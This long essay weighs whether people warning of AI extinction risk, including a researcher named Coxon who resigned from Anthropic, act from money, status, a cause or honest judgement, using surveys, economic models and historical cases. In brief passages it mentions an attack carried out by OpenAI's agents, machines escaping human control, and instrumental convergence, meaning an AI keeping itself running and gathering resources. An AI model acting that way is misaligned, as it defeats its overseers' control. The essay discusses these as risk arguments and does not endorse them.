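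The Nobel Peace Prize that Joseph Rotblat won in 1995 can't explain why he left the Manhattan Project in 1944. If the prize was worth $1 million to him, and in 1944 he gave himself a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever winning something like it, the prospect was worth about $22 to him then, discounted at 3 percent a year over 51 years. In 1985 he wrote that some colleagues who shared his doubts stayed because they feared for their careers.

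Status explains Rotblat's later work much better than it explains his decision to leave the Manhattan Project. Pugwash gave him standing among scientists and governments from the late 1950s, and he could see this. That would not make him insincere, but a critic could argue that the recognition helped to keep him going for four decades. An observer therefore has to ask separately why someone left and why they kept campaigning.

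Rotblat left in secret and explained himself fully only decades later, so a desire for status is very unlikely to explain his departure. It could explain Coxon's, because Coxon had a national newspaper ready to cover it.

### When a warning is also a business

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems until the company fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said the document in question was harmless and that he had angered managers by warning the board about weak security. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had turned down nearly $1 million in equity because accepting it meant signing OpenAI's exit agreement.

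Aschenbrenner's case differs from Kokotajlo's, though the two look similar. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that superintelligence could follow soon after, and that China could easily steal the technology from careless American companies. At about the same time, he started an investment firm of the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year.

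The essays advertised the fund, and the fund would profit if their forecast of rapid progress came true. The fund's terms aren't public, but investment funds traditionally charge about 2 percent a year, which on $1.5 billion would be $30 million whether or not the forecast is right. Refusing $1 million to keep the freedom to publish turned out to be very profitable, so a person seeking money might have done the same if he had foreseen this. Even someone who clearly gave up money to speak may therefore have had a financial motive.

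His fund is also some evidence that he believed his predictions of rapid AI progress, since he would lose his clients' money, and eventually the clients, if it didn't happen. The bet is no evidence of whether he believed his warnings of danger, because chip makers can prosper whether or not AI is safe. He also didn't argue against his own interest. He wanted the American government to secure the technology and stay ahead of China, not to halt its development, which would have hurt his fund badly.

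### Working for a mission

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak model workers who care about what their employer does. A worker's project either succeeds or fails, and it is more likely to succeed if she works harder. Her employer pays her a basic wage, plus a bonus if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gets satisfaction, which the employer doesn't pay for, from seeing a project she believes in succeed.

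Suppose the project's chance of success equals her effort *e*, and the burden of that effort on her is *e*²/2. She receives a bonus *b* and satisfaction *m* if the project succeeds, so she chooses the *e* that maximizes (*b* + *m*)*e* − *e*²/2, which is *e* = *b* + *m*. If success is worth 0.8 to the employer, his expected gain is (0.8 − *b*)(*b* + *m*). His best bonus is (0.8 − *m*)/2, or zero if *m* is 0.8 or more.

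| Satisfaction from success (*m*) | Best bonus | Chance of success | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80% | 0 |

A worker who believes in the project works harder for a smaller bonus. The first row extends this idea to a worker who thinks the project's success would do harm. She needs three times the bonus of the worker in the third row and succeeds a third as often, so she and her employer will probably part. Coxon's situation in his last weeks at Anthropic, when even a safety role gave him no relief, seems somewhat similar.

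The model predicts that people who believe in a cause will accept lower pay to work for it, choose employers who share it, and quit when an employer's aims diverge from their own. Unlike a wish for status, belief in a cause can motivate people who have no audience, so it can explain why some people leave quietly for a nonprofit and why some OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn* anonymously.

Besley and Ghatak also see a drawback when organisations attract workers who share their mission, because those workers resist changing it. A group that warns about AI attracts staff who agreed with the warning before anyone paid them. Their agreement is sincere, but agreement among fifty of them is hardly stronger evidence that the warning is right than agreement among ten.

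### Convinced before they joined

Some critics extend this point from nonprofits to the AI companies themselves. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who already held his views when he joined the industry and chose his moment to go public. Ben Goertzel has a cause of his own, having worked for decades on building AGI. He ties Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the greatest dangers. Its career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, has for years encouraged people to join AI companies and change them from within.

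Goertzel's most specific evidence is a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon reportedly received in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He attributes the claim to the Capital Research Center and calls the exact figure online gossip, because the records no longer seemed to be public. The report is accurate, since the foundation's 2022 tax return lists exactly that sum for a Jacob Coxon, as a research scholarship under its "long-term future scholarship program". The timing also fits, because Coxon described the period before he joined OpenAI in 2023 as a gap year.

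The money probably came from a programme recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million over two years for people at the start of their careers, as part of "growing the community" of people trying to improve the long-run future. So Coxon was probably in contact with the movement before he worked at any AI company, and a donor paid him to study the movement's concerns. The same return lists $114,050 under the same programme for a Nathan Calvin. The Encode lawyer who quickly reposted Coxon's thread has the same name.

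The scholarship isn't evidence that Coxon said anything for money. It was worth about a fiftieth of a $1 million grant of shares, and it came four years before he resigned. He was also open about the source of his fears, telling his profilers that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on how a more capable machine might escape human control, had shaped his view of the world when he was at school.

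Coxon's work at OpenAI doesn't look like infiltration. He spent his years there on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and stayed when a friend urged him to stop. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. Coxon says he assumed that governments would slow AI down if necessary, and that its progress in mathematics was then much faster than he had expected. This evidence suggests that he was already worried when he joined and became alarmed while working there.

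The distinction matters because a belief Coxon formed at school is not evidence about the companies. To use illustrative figures, someone who was already convinced might have a 10 percent chance of resigning and giving a warning if AI companies were reckless, and an 8 percent chance if they were careful. The warning would then be only 1.25 times as likely in the reckless case. For someone who arrived with no opinion, the chances might be 5 percent and 1 percent, making the warning five times as likely. Coxon's case probably lies between the two.

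Prior conviction could also make fear more common inside the companies, if frightened people are more likely to join. But the most frightened people, such as the researchers at MIRI, mostly refuse to work for AI companies, so those who join tend to be people who thought the danger manageable.

The Stanford Review makes the larger claim that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown. It reports that Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter organisational support, and it traces friendships, former jobs, a marriage and donations among those involved. It gets some details wrong; for instance, Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark runs it.

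Some coordination clearly took place. The quick reposts of an account with no followers, the early interview and the group chat all suggest that friends of Coxon knew what he was about to do. But people who work on AI risk are a small community, and such links would turn up whether they were conspiring or reacting to the same event. The same method would also connect The Stanford Review to the advocates, since Peter Thiel co-founded it and was later MIRI's lead donor. And OpenAI's own agents, not advocates, carried out the attack that set everything off.

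Neither critic repeats the original charge that Coxon exaggerates for pay. Goertzel says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The Stanford Review asks about the movement's "ultimate motives" without naming any, and grants that the movement's recommendations might reduce existential risk. Both object that Coxon and his allies were already convinced, and so concede that they are sincere.

### Whether a cause is an interest

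A critic could still call devotion to a cause an interest, since devoted people badly want to get their way. The English bishop Joseph Butler answered a version of this objection in sermons he published in 1726. He argued that someone who wants to help her neighbour is pleased when the neighbour does well, but only because she already cared about the neighbour. If everything a person wants counts as her interest, nobody ever makes a statement against interest, and accusing an advocate of having an interest doesn't distinguish her from anyone else.

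It is more useful to ask whether a false alarm would benefit the person who raises it. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglars even if there are none, whereas a homeowner who asks her neighbours to lock their doors benefits only if there are burglars about, and otherwise has bought locks for nothing. Most people who fear extinction from AI are more like the homeowner. If they are wrong and governments listen, they lose the medicines and wealth that AI might have brought, like everyone else.

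This answer assumes that advocates want roughly what their opponents want, and some evidence supports that. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that 82 percent of the pairs had conflicting conclusions. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger can't be controlled, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about questions such as how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues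 make no claim about why the speakers argued as they did, and guests may not give their real reasons on air.

Belief in a cause can still distort judgement. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker gains only if the project actually succeeds, but some people also enjoy the feeling of doing good, or have a group of friends who share the cause. Such a person has something to lose if the danger turns out to be small, even though she would then be safer. This gives her an incentive to keep believing in the danger, which biases her judgement without making her dishonest.

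A cause can also tempt people to exaggerate on purpose. Suppose an advocate thinks the chance of extinction is 5 percent and that even 1 percent would justify a halt, but expects the public to act only above 20 percent. She then has a reason to say 25, even though she will earn nothing by it. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this temptation in 1989, when he told *Discover* that scientists seeking public support had to offer "scary scenarios" and find a balance between being effective and being honest. He added that he hoped this meant being both.

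American courts treat loyalty to a group as a possible source of bias, even when no money is involved. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors tell a jury that a defence witness and the defendant belonged to the same secret prison gang, whose members had sworn to lie for one another. Effective altruism has no such rule, so shared membership in it is weaker evidence of bias, but a listener may reasonably want to know about it.

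An advocate who exaggerates the danger for the sake of a cause would probably give friends a lower figure than the public. Coxon's central claim is that he only repeated in public what AI researchers say to each other in private. Hubinger publicly put the risk above 10 percent while Anthropic was still paying him. This supports Coxon, but Hubinger is a colleague who shares the cause, so his estimate is not independent evidence.

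## Testing the interest explanation against other evidence

A critic who would see self-interest in anything an advocate did learns nothing about her motives from what she does. Such a critic can attribute her conduct to money, status or a cause, and switch when one explanation fails. The critic can say that a researcher who stays at an AI company is protecting her salary and that one who leaves wants to be famous, or that a public warning advertises the product and silence protects the share price. Any of these explanations may be true of somebody.

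The philosopher Karl Popper complained that he could think of no behaviour that Alfred Adler's psychology would fail to explain. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. An Adlerian could say that both men suffered from feelings of inferiority, so the murderer needed to prove that he dared commit a crime and the rescuer that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper thought this was the theory's great weakness, though Adler's admirers took it for a strength.

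The claim that advocates exaggerate AI danger for money is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a critic can predict which acts would bring in money and then check whether advocates do them. Critics can't test the broader claim that advocates act from some interest or other in this way, because that is true of everyone.

If talk of danger sells AI, chief executives should emphasize it when they need investors. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did the reverse in 2024. Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, published that September, did not mention extinction, and OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new investment nine days later. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October, was mostly about what could go right with AI, and Amazon promised Anthropic another $4 billion the next month. A critic could answer that investors wanted reassurance by then. That may be true, but the critic then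 has to specify when talk of danger attracts investors and when it doesn't, preferably before looking at what executives said.

### What each motive would lead people to do

| | Gain | Status | Cause | Honest judgement | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When they leave | After shares vest | When the press will notice | When the employer's aims diverge from theirs | Soon after learning something alarming | Coxon left two months before vesting. Kokotajlo risked vested shares. Leike and Sharma had probably vested some |
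| What they ask for | Rules the payer can live with | Whatever their audience admires | What their movement already wanted | Limits that fit the risk they describe | Chief executives ask for a joint slowdown, Coxon for a possible temporary ban, MIRI for a halt |
| Who speaks | People whose payer profits from alarm | People with an audience to win | People who were worried before they joined | People who know the subject, whoever pays them | All of these, including academics and staff of companies that opposed regulation |
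| When they change their minds | When the money moves | When their circle does | Rarely | When the evidence changes, in either direction | Many grew more worried as AI improved, and a few moved the other way |

Shares usually vest every month after the first vesting date, so the timing of a departure can reveal a financial motive only when someone leaves early. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years, so his timing doesn't show whether money influenced him. What he did next is more useful evidence, because he says he turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

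The kind of restraint advocates ask for is better evidence of their motives. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and that they could stop on their own. Stopping alone, unlike a joint slowdown, would clearly hurt a company, but Irving no longer works for either one and loses little by asking for it.

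Irving is one of twelve current and former AI company employees in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who signed *A Right to Warn* by name, put the chance at 10 percent or more. He called that absurdly high and said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade admits that the twelve are not a fair sample. It approached people through its own contacts, safety teams are overrepresented, and it had published only 12 of its 22 interviews. One of the twelve, Jeffrey Ladish, runs Palisade.

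Changes of mind are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the cause explanation. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded an alignment nonprofit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Both men became more alarmed, as people devoted to a cause might, but AI improved faster than most researchers had expected, so honest forecasters should have become more alarmed too.

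Cases where an advocate became less alarmed are therefore more informative. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, the scenario that made him famous, and that his forecast was now around 2030. Someone protecting his reputation as a forecaster, or the urgency of his cause, would have had reason to keep quiet.

### Warnings older than the companies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the theory of a corporate plot "clearly false". Part of his evidence is that the chief executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.

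Amodei is his best case. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei debated strategy on AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page exchange. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared companies would race to build the technology and neglect safety, and that he hoped somebody could make them cooperate. He asked for much the same thing nine years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so he did not invent the position for Anthropic's stock market listing.

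The evidence about Elon Musk and Altman is weaker than Alexander suggests. When Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", he had already invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another AI startup, though he said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. Alexander says Musk had no business ventures in AI at that point. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Three months later he was proposing a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, and OpenAI opened that December. Altman's post also asked for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which is close to what critics now accuse the companies of wanting.

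People outside the companies had been worried for longer. Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, gives a year-by-year account in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet. In 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, she went to California to stay with people who feared AI, and about twenty of them lived in the area.

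A reader who commented on Grace's post asked whether AI risk was invented to hype companies and answered "Obviously not", but could not immediately say no to whether companies now use it for that. The fact that people worried about AI risk early on can't settle how executives use a belief they sincerely hold. Another reader pointed out that people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to found AI companies. Amodei's belief and his fortune may both come from that expectation, in which case the fortune didn't produce the belief, though it could still affect when and how loudly he speaks.

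### Researchers whom no AI company pays

The scope premise holds that people who gave something up resemble the advocates who did not. If so, people with nothing to gain should share the advocates' worry. Alexander names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, as experts unaffiliated with any major AI company. Hinton had worked for Google for ten years, so only Bengio, a professor in Montreal, fits that description. Since 2025 Bengio has run LawZero, a nonprofit whose donors include Jaan Tallinn, but he began warning about AI two years earlier.

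Alexander's broader evidence is the 2024 edition of a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, but AI Impacts says in its summary only that they had published at top venues, and many people who do so work in industry.

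| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of a catastrophic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | About 10% | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a question about long-run outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports. Later surveys also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the 2024 median comes from that question. That wording includes a world where people survive but never regain power over their future, so it is wrong to report that half of the researchers put the chance of everyone dying at 10 percent or more.

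The wording of the question also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question. The median estimate was 5 percent among those asked about AI advances in general and 10 percent among those asked specifically about people's inability to control AI, even though such a disaster can't be more likely to result from loss of control than from AI advances of any kind. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

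Low response rates raise the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method, Grace says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to answer, and that in 2023 about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it is also a reason not to treat the figure as expert knowledge.

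Part of the result holds whatever the researchers who did not reply believe. In 2024, 1,489 people answered the question on extinction or disempowerment, according to SMARTmania. The median answer was 10 percent, so at least 745 of them gave 10 percent or more. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the chance was zero, those 745 would be about one in twenty of the people AI Impacts contacted. On that assumption, several hundred published researchers are seriously worried, but they are not a majority of the field.

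AI Impacts has an interest of its own. Grace helped found it because she thought AI risk might be the most important thing to work on. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of its links to effective altruism and of its questions about extinction, which critics say promote the idea. The FAQ replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the researchers have little reason to please any particular donor. Grace also wants the percentages treated as rough estimates, a caveat that someone inflating a threat would be less likely to volunteer.

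A survey by the news site Cybernews gives a partial check from outside the field. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, it questioned 103 people who had published on AI or contributed to such papers. Nearly 40 percent wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Most saw the greater dangers in how people would use AI, and almost half expected its long-run effect to be good. The sample is small, and the survey took place a month after Coxon's warning, when the subject was being widely discussed. But like the larger surveys, it found that many researchers are worried and that they disagree widely.

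### Companies that reassure

Many technology executives prefer to reassure the public, which counts against the theory that warning of danger is good for business. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI company, said in 2023 that he had never worried about AI.

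A critic could fairly reply that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have other things to sell, and that a company selling only AI may gain more from seeming to own something terrifying. Arthur Mensch looks like a counterexample, since he runs Mistral, a French company that sells little except AI, and has likened talk of AGI to a wish to create God. But Mistral is well behind the leaders and publishes many of its models for anyone to download, so strict rules would hurt it. Regulatory capture would lead us to expect warnings from the leaders and reassurance from their followers, but we would see the same pattern if the people closest to the most powerful systems were the most alarmed by them.

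Comparing people paid by the same company gives a cleaner test. Yann LeCun dismissed the danger for years as Meta's chief AI scientist. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's newer AI laboratory, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" if the trend went unmanaged. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the public statement on extinction risk in 2023, the year Nadella said he was not worried. Meta's interests can't explain both LeCun's view and Zhao's. Something else explains at least part of the difference, whether temperament, what each man has seen, or honest disagreement about hard questions.

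### The critics' own interests

If a financial interest is a reason to doubt warnings about AI, it is also a reason to doubt reassurances. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Andrew Ng, who called extinction "much more science fiction than science", runs a fund that builds AI startups and a company that teaches people to use AI. Michael Burry, who called the push to slow down "self-serving", disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir in late 2025. If he still held such positions a year later, he would have profited when investors came to see AI as hype.

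Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues from the December 2024 survey that "the field can’t agree on anything". A quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Mechanize, the startup that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, which advertises jobs there at $300,000 to $400,000 a year. The sponsorship gives little reason to doubt the figures, which are correct and which anyone can check. It gives more reason to question what he chose to stress, because the same figures show that three quarters of the researchers put the chance at 1 percent or higher.

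The industry also pays for political advertising. Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend without limit on American elections, has received large sums from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored that state's AI safety law. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the fund's nonprofit arm ran advertisements asking lawmakers for AI standards that would let American companies win. Brockman's spending is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI wants strict rules to shut out its competitors, and fits more easily with the company wanting a single weak standard.

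Advocates of restraint have also questioned their opponents' motives. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips from China, and asked whether someone was paying them. The similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't show whether anyone paid for the posts. Johnston is an advocate himself, as he runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against misconduct by AI companies.

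Safety groups organise influencers openly. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips came to learn how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. A reader who thinks coordinated posts discredit the opponents of a chip bill should think at least a little less of these videos too. Coordination would not show that the message was false in either case.

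### Sincere warnings that grow

The accuracy premise, that warnings not made for gain are not inflated, can fail even if everyone who warned about AI in 2026 was sincere, because a warning can become exaggerated when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent "within the next decade", which means by 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Her mistake shortened the period by six years, although she had good reason not to exaggerate the danger, since she was arguing that no data supports such percentages. She probably mixed Hubinger's figure with Coxon's statement that people building AI feared it could kill everyone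 by the end of the decade.

Audiences also choose which warnings to amplify. Fortune compared Coxon's resignation with earlier ones and noted that Hinton had warned in 2023, when AI mostly astonished people and nobody was yet protesting about data centres. American opinion turned against data centres only in February and March 2026. The newsletter Interconnects says that Coxon "stumbled into this new powder keg", because fear holds people's attention. The public may therefore hear far more alarm in one year than in another even if researchers' beliefs haven't changed.

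Self-selection can inflate a whole field's estimate of the risk without anyone exaggerating. If only the most worried quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey went to work on AI safety, everyone in the field would put the risk at 25 percent or higher, although the median researcher surveyed says 10. A similar gap appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about the long-run effects of human-level AI. People at two conferences on general AI gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 24 percent, while respondents from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave it 8 percent.

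The conference-goers may have known more about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that keeping itself running and gathering resources would help a machine reach almost any goal. Learning the argument may make people worried, or worried people may seek it out, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. It would help to follow new AI researchers for several years and ask for their estimates of the risk before and after they study the arguments.

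Once people are in the field, they mostly hear from one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological island". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, gives urgency, rather than comfort, as one reason: someone who expects AGI to take off within two years will not want to spend time writing papers. But researchers who skip journals also miss reviewers who don't share the assumption that time is short, and so lose one check on that assumption.

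Sincere people have bet money on forecasts that turned out to be wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions that decade, far fewer than he had forecast. In 1980 he and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would be more expensive by 1990. The metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet is good evidence that Ehrlich believed the world was running short of resources, but it is not evidence that he was right.

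### Interested warnings that are true

The opposite mistake is to reject a claim because of where it came from, which logicians call the genetic fallacy. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the CFC gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, publicly supported international limits on them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer whatever the company's motive.

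A speaker's interests do matter when nobody can check the claim, as with Hubinger's figure. But a listener can examine each step of an argument, whoever proposed it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, asks that advocates' claims be testable, as Popper asked of Adler's. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says of claims about extinction, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Researchers can test the steps that would lead to extinction, though they can't test extinction itself in advance.

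In one proposed step, an AI system designs and releases a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus requires many steps done in exactly the right order and at the right temperature, and that drug design would be very easy if such steps usually worked. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who used to work at MIRI, thinks a more capable system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Their disagreement depends on how much practical skill a system could supply from a distance, and on whether laboratories would notice what they were making.
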